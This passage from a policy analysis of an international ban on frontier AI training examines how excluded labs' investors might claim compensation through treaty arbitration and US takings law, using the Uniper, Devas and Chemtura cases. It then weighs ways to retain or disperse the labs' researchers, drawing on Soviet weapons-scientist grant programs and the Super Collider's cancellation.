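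RWE accepted its defeat, but Uniper appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The law firm Van Doorne expected a ruling no earlier than the end of 2026 (*Climate Change Litigation in Nederland*, 2025).

### Warnings and transition periods for AI

An AI investor today has a better argument than Uniper had. The Dutch court relied mostly on clear conditions set by the government, whereas the warnings about AI have so far come from researchers and chief executives. No major government has told data center investors that frontier training may have to stop. In January 2025, President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a data center program they said could cost $500 billion.

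Governments that might join a joint project could change this by issuing a formal warning now. A warning would work faster than it did for coal, because Uniper made one decision about a plant meant to last until around 2050, whereas a data center owner buys new chips every few years. Each purchase is a new investment, made in light of any warnings issued by then. Five years after a clear warning, most of the chips an owner could claim compensation for would be ones it bought despite the warning.

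A short transition would also be worth more to a chip owner than to a power company. In the earlier example of a chip with four years left, the first two years account for about 75 percent of its $31,000 value. By comparison, MPP3 will run on coal for about 15 years out of perhaps 40. But a two-year transition would give a lab time for several more frontier runs. A government that believed the next model might be dangerous could hardly allow that, so it would have to rely on early warnings or pay compensation.

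### Devas and the security exception

In January 2005 Antrix, an Indian state company, agreed to lease radio spectrum to Devas, a startup that planned to offer wireless internet and video across India. The lease covered 70 megahertz on two satellites that India had yet to build. India annulled the contract in February 2011, saying it needed the spectrum for the armed forces and other public uses.

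Investors in Devas brought two treaty claims over the same decision. One group, largely funded by American venture capital firms, had invested through Mauritius, which, unlike the United States, had a treaty with India. Deutsche Telekom used Germany's treaty with India, although it held its shares through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The Mauritian investors' tribunal decided by majority that India's security interests covered 60 percent of the spectrum, the part meant for the military. It found that India had expropriated the remaining 40 percent and treated the investors unfairly (IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018)). The dissenting arbitrator, David Haigh, thought India's only settled aim in 2011 was to get out of the contract as cheaply as possible, so there was no decision about military needs to justify dividing the spectrum. Deutsche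 Telekom's tribunal rejected the security defense entirely and found in December 2017 that India had breached the fair and equitable treatment standard (IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal*).

| | Mauritian investors (CC/Devas) | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|
| What the security clause allowed | Action "directed to" protecting essential security | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" for it |
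| Spectrum it covered | 60% | None |
| Share of Devas | About 37.6% | About 19% |
| Award in 2020, before interest | $111.3 million | About $100 million |
| Award for each 1% of Devas | $3.0 million | About $5 million |

The Mauritian award implies that the whole company was worth

$111.3 million ÷ (0.4 × 0.376) ≈ $740 million

although Devas had never launched its service. Without the security deduction, these investors would have received about $278 million. Part of the difference between the cases comes from the treaties, since it is easier to show that a measure was directed at security than that it was necessary. But the arbitrators also read the same events differently.

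Courts in The Hague and Switzerland refused to set the awards aside. India didn't pay, and investors have pursued its assets abroad, as *The Indian Satellite Saga and Retaliation* describes. Indian investigators meanwhile opened a fraud case against Devas. In January 2022 India's Supreme Court upheld an order to liquidate the company for fraud, and a Delhi court later annulled a separate $562.5 million award that Devas had won against Antrix. Even so, in June 2025 the US Supreme Court let investors continue trying to collect that award from Antrix in America.

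A joint AI project could easily have the same mixed motives as India. A ban that keeps dangerous models out of private hands serves security, but it also protects the project's revenue if the project sells its own models to the excluded labs' customers. Governments should therefore record their security reasons when they decide who may train, and keep the project's commercial plans out of that decision.

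### Chemtura and the police powers defense

Chemtura v. Canada, decided in 2010, is a closer comparison to a training ban than the Devas cases, because Canada stopped a private activity on safety grounds, whereas Devas lost a contract with the state. Chemtura, an American company, sold canola seed treatments containing the insecticide lindane. Canada's pesticide regulator got producers to agree to phase out this use by the end of 1999, reviewed lindane's safety, and then cancelled Chemtura's remaining registrations because of the risk to workers. The company claimed about $83 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

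The tribunal rejected the whole claim. Lindane products made up a fairly small part of the Canadian subsidiary's sales, so the loss was not large enough to count as expropriation. The tribunal added that the ban would have been a valid use of police powers in any case, because Canada had acted without discrimination and out of concern for health and the environment. It declined to judge whether the regulator's science was right. The same approach would help a government defend a training ban, since experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are.

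A lab could argue that its case differs from Chemtura's because frontier training matters far more to its business than lindane did to Chemtura's. It could also argue that Canada banned lindane treatments for everyone, whereas a joint project would continue the training that the lab was forbidden to do. The project could answer that its tighter security makes the same training safer, but it would need evidence. An excluded lab with equally good security might have a reasonable claim of discrimination.

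### Which AI investments have a treaty

The United States has never had an investment treaty with Japan, the United Arab Emirates, India or most of western Europe that allows arbitration. The table covers some of the best-known foreign stakes in AI. (MGX is an Abu Dhabi state investment company and GIC a Singapore state fund.)

| Investor and place | Treaty | Could the investor start arbitration? |
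|---|---|---|
| SoftBank in the United States | US–Japan friendship treaty, 1953 | No, but Japan could sue at the International Court of Justice |
| MGX in the United States | None | No |
| GIC, as a shareholder in Anthropic | US–Singapore trade agreement, 2004 | Yes, but the security exception is broad |
| MGX in France | France–UAE investment treaty, 1991 | Probably |
| Microsoft in Germany | US–Germany friendship treaty, 1954 | No |
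| Microsoft in Poland | US–Poland treaty, 1990 | Yes |
| Amazon in South Korea | US–Korea trade agreement, 2012 | Yes, unless Korea invokes security |
| Google in India | None | No |
| Microsoft in the UAE | None | No |

Chemtura could not bring its claim today, because Canada and the United States dropped investor-state arbitration between them when they replaced NAFTA. The Energy Charter Treaty might cover a power plant next to a data center, but it is unlikely to cover the data center's chips.

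Companies can fill some of these gaps. Microsoft, for instance, could hold its Emirati data centers through a British subsidiary, because Britain has a treaty with the UAE. It would have to do this before a dispute was foreseeable, and some treaties let governments refuse protection to shell companies.

The security clauses differ even more than those in the Devas cases. The US–Singapore agreement allows any measure a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, so a tribunal can review little beyond the government's good faith. Under the US–Korea agreement, a tribunal must accept the exception once a government invokes it. The older Polish treaty protects only measures that are actually necessary, so Poland would have to convince the arbitrators that its measure was.

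### A claim against Poland

Suppose an American company owns a data center with 100,000 chips in Poland. Poland joins the joint project and bans frontier training at the middle threshold used earlier. The treaty covers the company because it is American and owns property in Poland.

Its expropriation claim would probably fail. In the earlier example, the ban cuts a chip's value by 63 percent, from $31,000 to $11,400, but the company still controls the data center and can sell inference. The claim would be much stronger if inspectors had all the chips switched off for good.

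A claim under the fair and equitable treatment standard has a better chance if Poland made a promise, for example if a minister guaranteed in writing that the company could train models of any size for ten years and the company bought the chips because of it. Without such a guarantee, Poland could argue, as the Netherlands did, that a careful investor should have expected limits.

Poland would then invoke security. The arbitrators might ask whether licensing or permanent inspectors would have worked as well as a ban. Suppose they follow the first Devas tribunal and find that security justifies 60 percent of the measure. The damages are

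100,000 × ($31,000 − $11,400) × 0.4 = $784 million

If the case takes six years and the tribunal adds 5 percent compound interest, Poland would owe about $1.05 billion. Even if the company had only a 20 percent chance of winning that amount, the claim would have an expected value of about $210 million, while bringing it might cost $10 million. Governments should therefore expect investors to bring many claims that are likely to fail.

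### The takings clause in the United States

An owner in the United States could sue under the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment. Foreign owners such as MGX and SoftBank have this right too, so the lack of a treaty matters less to them. If the joint project seized chips or trained models, the government would have to pay. If it only banned training, a court would probably apply the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test. The Supreme Court has also said that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make it worthless. The closest precedent may be United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958). In 1942 the government had closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for war production, and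 the Court held that the government owed nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. A claim based on broken promises is weaker under the takings clause than in treaty arbitration, but the clause has no security exception.

### What the founding treaty could change

Governments could settle much of this in the treaty that creates the joint project. The simplest option is a clause exempting the training ban from investment treaties between member countries. In 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves, including the sunset clauses that would have protected existing investments for years afterward. The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP lets its members exempt tobacco rules from arbitration, and a clause on training could be just as narrow.

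Such a waiver can't take rights from investors in countries that stay out. If France joined the project and the UAE didn't, MGX could still bring a claim under the treaty between the two countries. Companies might also move their holdings to non-member countries during the negotiations. Governments should therefore announce the plan for a waiver early, which would make later moves look like abuse. A treaty also couldn't remove takings claims in the United States, because the Constitution prevails over treaties.

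The members could instead cap damages at what an investor had spent and not yet recovered. This would greatly reduce damages for companies valued mainly on future profits. The Mauritian investors had put about $32 million into Devas, less than a third of their award. The cap would save less on chips, because owners pay so much for them up front. If the Polish chips are like the two-year-old ones in the earlier purchase example, their unrecovered cost is about $26,700 each. Subtracting their remaining value of $11,400 each leaves $15,300 per chip, or $1.53 billion for all 100,000. The total without the cap would be $1.96 billion. Both totals are before any security deduction.

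A fund could pay owners faster and make lawsuits less attractive. In 1981 the United States ended its citizens' lawsuits against Iran and sent the claims to a special tribunal in The Hague. The agreement put $1 billion of frozen Iranian money into an account to pay Americans who won their claims, and Iran had to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in Dames & Moore v. Regan.

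The joint project could pay into a similar account from its sales. Suppose accepted claims total $30 billion, and the project starts with $5 billion and adds 5 percent of its $60 billion yearly revenue. It would pay the claims in full in a little over eight years, or settle them in about four if owners accepted about 57 cents on the dollar. In exchange, owners would give up all other claims, as RWE and LEAG did in their contract with the German government.

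The fund should pay domestic and foreign owners by the same rules. If foreign owners could get more through arbitration, every large lab would have a reason to hold its data centers through a foreign subsidiary long before any ban.

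## Keeping or dispersing researchers: Soviet weapons scientists

Investment treaties and takings law protect a lab's owners but not its researchers. The researchers would lose much of their work and could take what they know to another employer or country. Western governments faced a similar problem after 1991 and paid tens of thousands of Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The money helped keep scientists in research but also helped weapons institutes stay open.

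### The International Science and Technology Center

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons institutes employed 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists, according to estimates in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Their pay then shrank or stopped. In 1996 the staff of one nuclear weapons laboratory had gone unpaid for more than five months (PONARS Eurasia). Igor Domaradskij, who had run a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

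The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It made its first grants in 1994, and a sister center in Ukraine followed a year later. Scientists applied as a team through their institute, and their own government had to approve the proposal and certify their weapons experience. American officials generally turned down teams in which fewer than half of the scientists had been senior weapons specialists. They also checked proposals for military uses, and rejected one for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also launch several warheads.

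Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, in their personal bank accounts. The average Russian worker earned about $4 a day, so 50 days of grant work paid roughly what the average worker earned in a year. Few scientists worked on the grants full time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on projects that the State Department funded through the two centers in 2000, 3,156 worked 50 days or fewer and only 207 worked 200 or more.

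The centers' staff interviewed scientists in confidence and checked their timesheets. But they had to give each institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and they had no right to know what the scientists did for the rest of the year. GAO pointed out that the agreements let Russian scientists continue nuclear weapons research for their institutes.

By 2009 the Moscow center had allocated $836 million and given grants to 73,152 people, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010). That is about $11,400 per person over 15 years. The center's first director had estimated that there were about 60,000 core weapons specialists, so some of the money must have gone to other people. The center's *Fact Sheet* gives about $1.5 billion for the years when Russia was the host, and probably counts some funding that the $836 million figure leaves out.

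A similar program at the US Energy Department had the same problem. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects, which had paid about 6,450 people. More than half had never claimed weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the Moscow center did (The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*).

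In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the International Science and Technology Center. Russia had become much richer, and its ambassador in Washington said the center's mission was accomplished. At the time, the center had 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million to wind down. Russia stayed until 2015 so scientists could finish them, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

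### Whether the grants worked

Nobody knows how many weapons scientists helped hostile governments. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Schweitzer may not have been neutral, since he had been the center's first director, but his judgment is consistent with the fact that no mass recruitment is known.

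Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure the danger with a survey. They questioned more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a hostile state. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, compares those with and without Western grants. Of the scientists who had received one, 12 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, against 25 percent of those who had not. (Half of the sample had received a grant, so these figures imply 18.5 percent overall. The summary gives 21, so the calculations must differ somewhere.)

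With about 300 people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the grants may not have caused it. Scientists who won Western money may already have had more Western contacts and less interest in moving to Iran. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would help, but only about 70 people in the sample had applied and failed. The program being evaluated also paid for the survey, and grant holders may have given the answers they thought their funders wanted. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes, and the sample left out anyone who had already gone abroad.

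*Saving Soviet Science* (2017), by the economist Ina Ganguli, better separates cause from effect by using a grant program's eligibility rule. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any Soviet scientist with at least three publications in qualifying journals since 1988. The program reached more than 28,000 people. A scientist with papers in 1988, 1990 and 1992 qualified, while a colleague with papers in 1987, 1990 and 1992 just missed. The two were probably similar otherwise, so a later difference between such groups is likely to come from the grant.

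The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*. Being on the right side of the line raised a scientist's chance of getting the grant by only about 15 percentage points, partly because many eligible people didn't apply. Scientists just above the line published about 0.4 more papers each from 1994 to 1997. If the grant caused the whole difference, its effect on those who received it because of the rule was

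0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

A fuller statistical model estimated that the grant added 1.9 papers, compared with an average of 1.7 for scientists just below the cut-off. The grant also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of about 50 percent. These are very large effects for $500, and the estimate is less certain because scientists just above the cut-off were only slightly more likely to receive a grant.

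The effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and sources of funding. In Moscow, the grant seems to have reduced emigration instead. A separate $1,000 grant for research teams may have helped their leaders emigrate, perhaps by keeping them productive enough to attract foreign employers.

Ganguli studied basic scientists, most of whom had no weapons secrets to sell, and counted people as having left science when they stopped publishing. A physicist who joined a secret missile program would look the same in these data as one who opened a shop. So Ganguli's work can't show whether grants kept expertise away from hostile states. Ball and Gerber's work can't show this either, because they measured only what people said they would consider.

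### The Super Collider

Congress dispersed a large research team in October 1993, when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The project had spent about $2 billion and employed roughly 2,000 people. Congress provided $640 million to close it, and full-time employees could get up to 90 days' termination pay, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). If the average salary was $60,000, this pay totaled at most $30 million, less than 5 percent of the closing budget.

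Where people went depended on what else they could do. Most of the Harvard professors involved had other projects to return to, but the university laid off two engineers (The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*). Some of the collider's scientists left physics. American particle physicists who wanted to continue turned to the Large Hadron Collider, then planned at the European laboratory CERN (The Scientist's *Notebook*). In 2012, physicists there found what was very likely the Higgs boson, the kind of discovery the Texas collider was meant to make (APS's *October 1993*).

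Congress had no reason to care where the physicists took their knowledge, but a government that banned frontier training would have to care where its AI researchers went, especially if the best-equipped alternative lab was in a country outside the agreement.

### Research that would stay legal

Under a simple training ban, an excluded lab's researchers could study whatever they liked, as long as their training runs stayed below the threshold. The MIRI agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

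Article VIII in a version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would cover research on better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many sites or ordinary consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled activities, and no country could fund, teach or publish Banned research.

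The restrictions could rule out some of the safest-looking jobs at an excluded lab, because they cover new ways of creating frontier models that make them more efficient to use. An engineer who moved from training large models to making them cheaper to run might need permission, even though inference would be the lab's main remaining business.

The limits on teaching and publishing would also face constitutional objections in the United States. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban violates free speech.

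Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The people able to advance frontier AI probably number from thousands to tens of thousands, so interviewing all of them is feasible. If there are 20,000, and each interviewer can see 200 a year, 100 interviewers could meet everyone annually.

Interviews would work much better against large secret projects than small ones. Suppose each interview with a participant has a 10 percent chance of exposing the project, and the chances are independent. For a team of 30, the probability that at least one interview exposes it is

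1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

For a team of five it is only 41 percent. A small team could do useful work, because the agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, enough for many small tests of new training methods. Breaking up a lab could therefore make research limits harder to enforce if its former staff kept working together in small groups.

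Some researchers might welcome the rules. More than 1,200 people signed the July statement on pacing AI development. Researchers who support a ban are more likely to report a violation, but whistleblowers would need legal protection and probably some guarantee of income.

### How a fall in the share price weakens a lab

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Researchers who leave keep their vested shares and lose the rest, so only the unvested shares give them a reason to stay. That reason weakens when the share price falls.

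Take a researcher with a salary of $400,000 and 10,000 shares vesting each year. At Anthropic's price of $98.85 on November 30, 2026, the shares add $988,500 a year, for a total of about $1.39 million. If a ban halves the price, the total drops to $894,000, or 36 percent less. (The salary and the number of shares are invented.)

Making up the difference in cash would cost $494 million a year for 1,000 such researchers. Anthropic could easily pay that, since it is less than 1 percent of what the company owes its suppliers in a year. A lab with little cash would have to issue new shares at the lower price, which would reduce the value of existing shares. If researchers left anyway, investors might take it as bad news and push the price down further.

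Contracts would not stop many of these researchers from leaving for a competitor. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements not to work for one. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two founders of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI, and another researcher went with them. Pay can also be a strong reason to move. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed this.

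After a ban, most excluded labs would have the same problems, so they would be less able to poach researchers from each other. The joint project and its contractors would have an advantage in hiring because only they could legally do frontier training, and a contractor's shares might rise as the excluded labs' shares fell. Some researchers would probably accept less money to keep doing the work they know.

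### Where the researchers could go

The table compares the main choices for the 1,000 researchers in the example.

| Choice | Cost | Who could restart frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| The joint project hires them | $0.9 billion a year to match their reduced pay | The project |
| The lab moves them to products or safety research | $1.4 billion a year at their old pay, less what their work earns | The lab, after some delay |
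| The lab pays them to wait | $1.4 billion a year at their old pay | The lab, fairly quickly |
| The lab lays them off with 90 days' salary | $0.1 billion, once | Anyone who hires enough of them |
| Governments pay for university posts | $0.3 billion a year at $300,000 each | No one, quickly |

The simplest answer is for the joint project to hire the researchers it wants. This puts their knowledge to lawful use and makes it harder for the lab to restart. But the project may not need everyone, and security checks could exclude many foreign researchers.

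AT&T's satellite engineers could move to other work at Bell Labs, and a large AI company could offer its researchers similar transfers. Anthropic reassigned staff during its summer pause, but such moves are easier when everyone expects them to be temporary. Safety research is closer to their previous work, but some of it also makes models more capable, so inspectors would have to judge it project by project, as American officials did with the Soviet scientists' proposals.

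Paying people to wait has a precedent in AI. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year, long enough for much of what they know about current models to become outdated. But this is a poor way to preserve a team for five years, because the researchers' skills would become outdated too.

Layoffs cost a lab little but create a risk for others, because researchers may take their knowledge abroad. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and those on an H-1B work visa usually have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. These rules would force some of them out even if the government feared losing their knowledge. The government could avoid this by extending their visas when the ban took effect.

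University posts would keep people in research, but academics are expected to teach and publish, which spreads knowledge. People also spread knowledge by moving. In another study, Ganguli compared Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who didn't. After the move, the emigrants' old papers gained citations relative to the others. Those papers were already available before the move, so an AI researcher with unpublished methods could presumably pass on much more.

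### Keeping teams together or splitting them up

A team that stays together can restart quickly if the ban ends or the lab decides to break it. How long that ability lasts depends on how quickly people leave. After five years, 59 percent of the team remains if 10 percent leaves each year, but only 17 percent if 30 percent leaves each year. The lab would still have its code, records and existing models, which could help a smaller team catch up, but its methods would fall further behind the joint project's every year.

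An excluded lab would therefore have little reason to pay for an idle team unless it expected the ban to be short. Most teams would probably break up without a government order, and officials would have to worry more about where the members went.

Dispersal is fairly safe if the agreement covers nearly every country with enough chips for frontier training, because few people could use what the researchers spread. If several countries with enough chips stay outside, keeping researchers where they are becomes more important than preventing their lab from restarting, since inspectors can watch the lab's clusters but not a foreign government's. The United States made a similar choice in the 1990s when it accepted that grants might help Russia's weapons institutes survive. Russia already had nuclear weapons, whereas scientists who left might have helped Iran get its first.

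Money would be less effective with AI researchers than it was in Russia. The Soviet scientists' pay had collapsed, so a few hundred dollars could change a career. AI researchers have more options, like the Moscow scientists in Ganguli's study. The grant did not affect whether those scientists stayed in science. A government outside the agreement could also offer 100 researchers $10 million each for $1 billion, much less than the chips they needed would cost. Grants might keep people who would rather stay, but probably not those who want to build the most powerful model wherever they can.

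For the first group, governments could copy the Moscow center's practice of paying scientists directly. Each researcher would receive a grant for lawful work in any member country and could take it to a new employer, so governments would not be paying the lab to keep its team together. At $500,000 each, grants for 10,000 researchers would cost $5 billion a year. The joint project could reduce that cost by hiring some of them.

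The grants would also need to last for several years. Many of the center's projects ran for only a year or two, and Russia could withdraw from the program by decree. A researcher deciding whether to move a family abroad would want a firmer promise, so governments should set aside the money before the ban begins.
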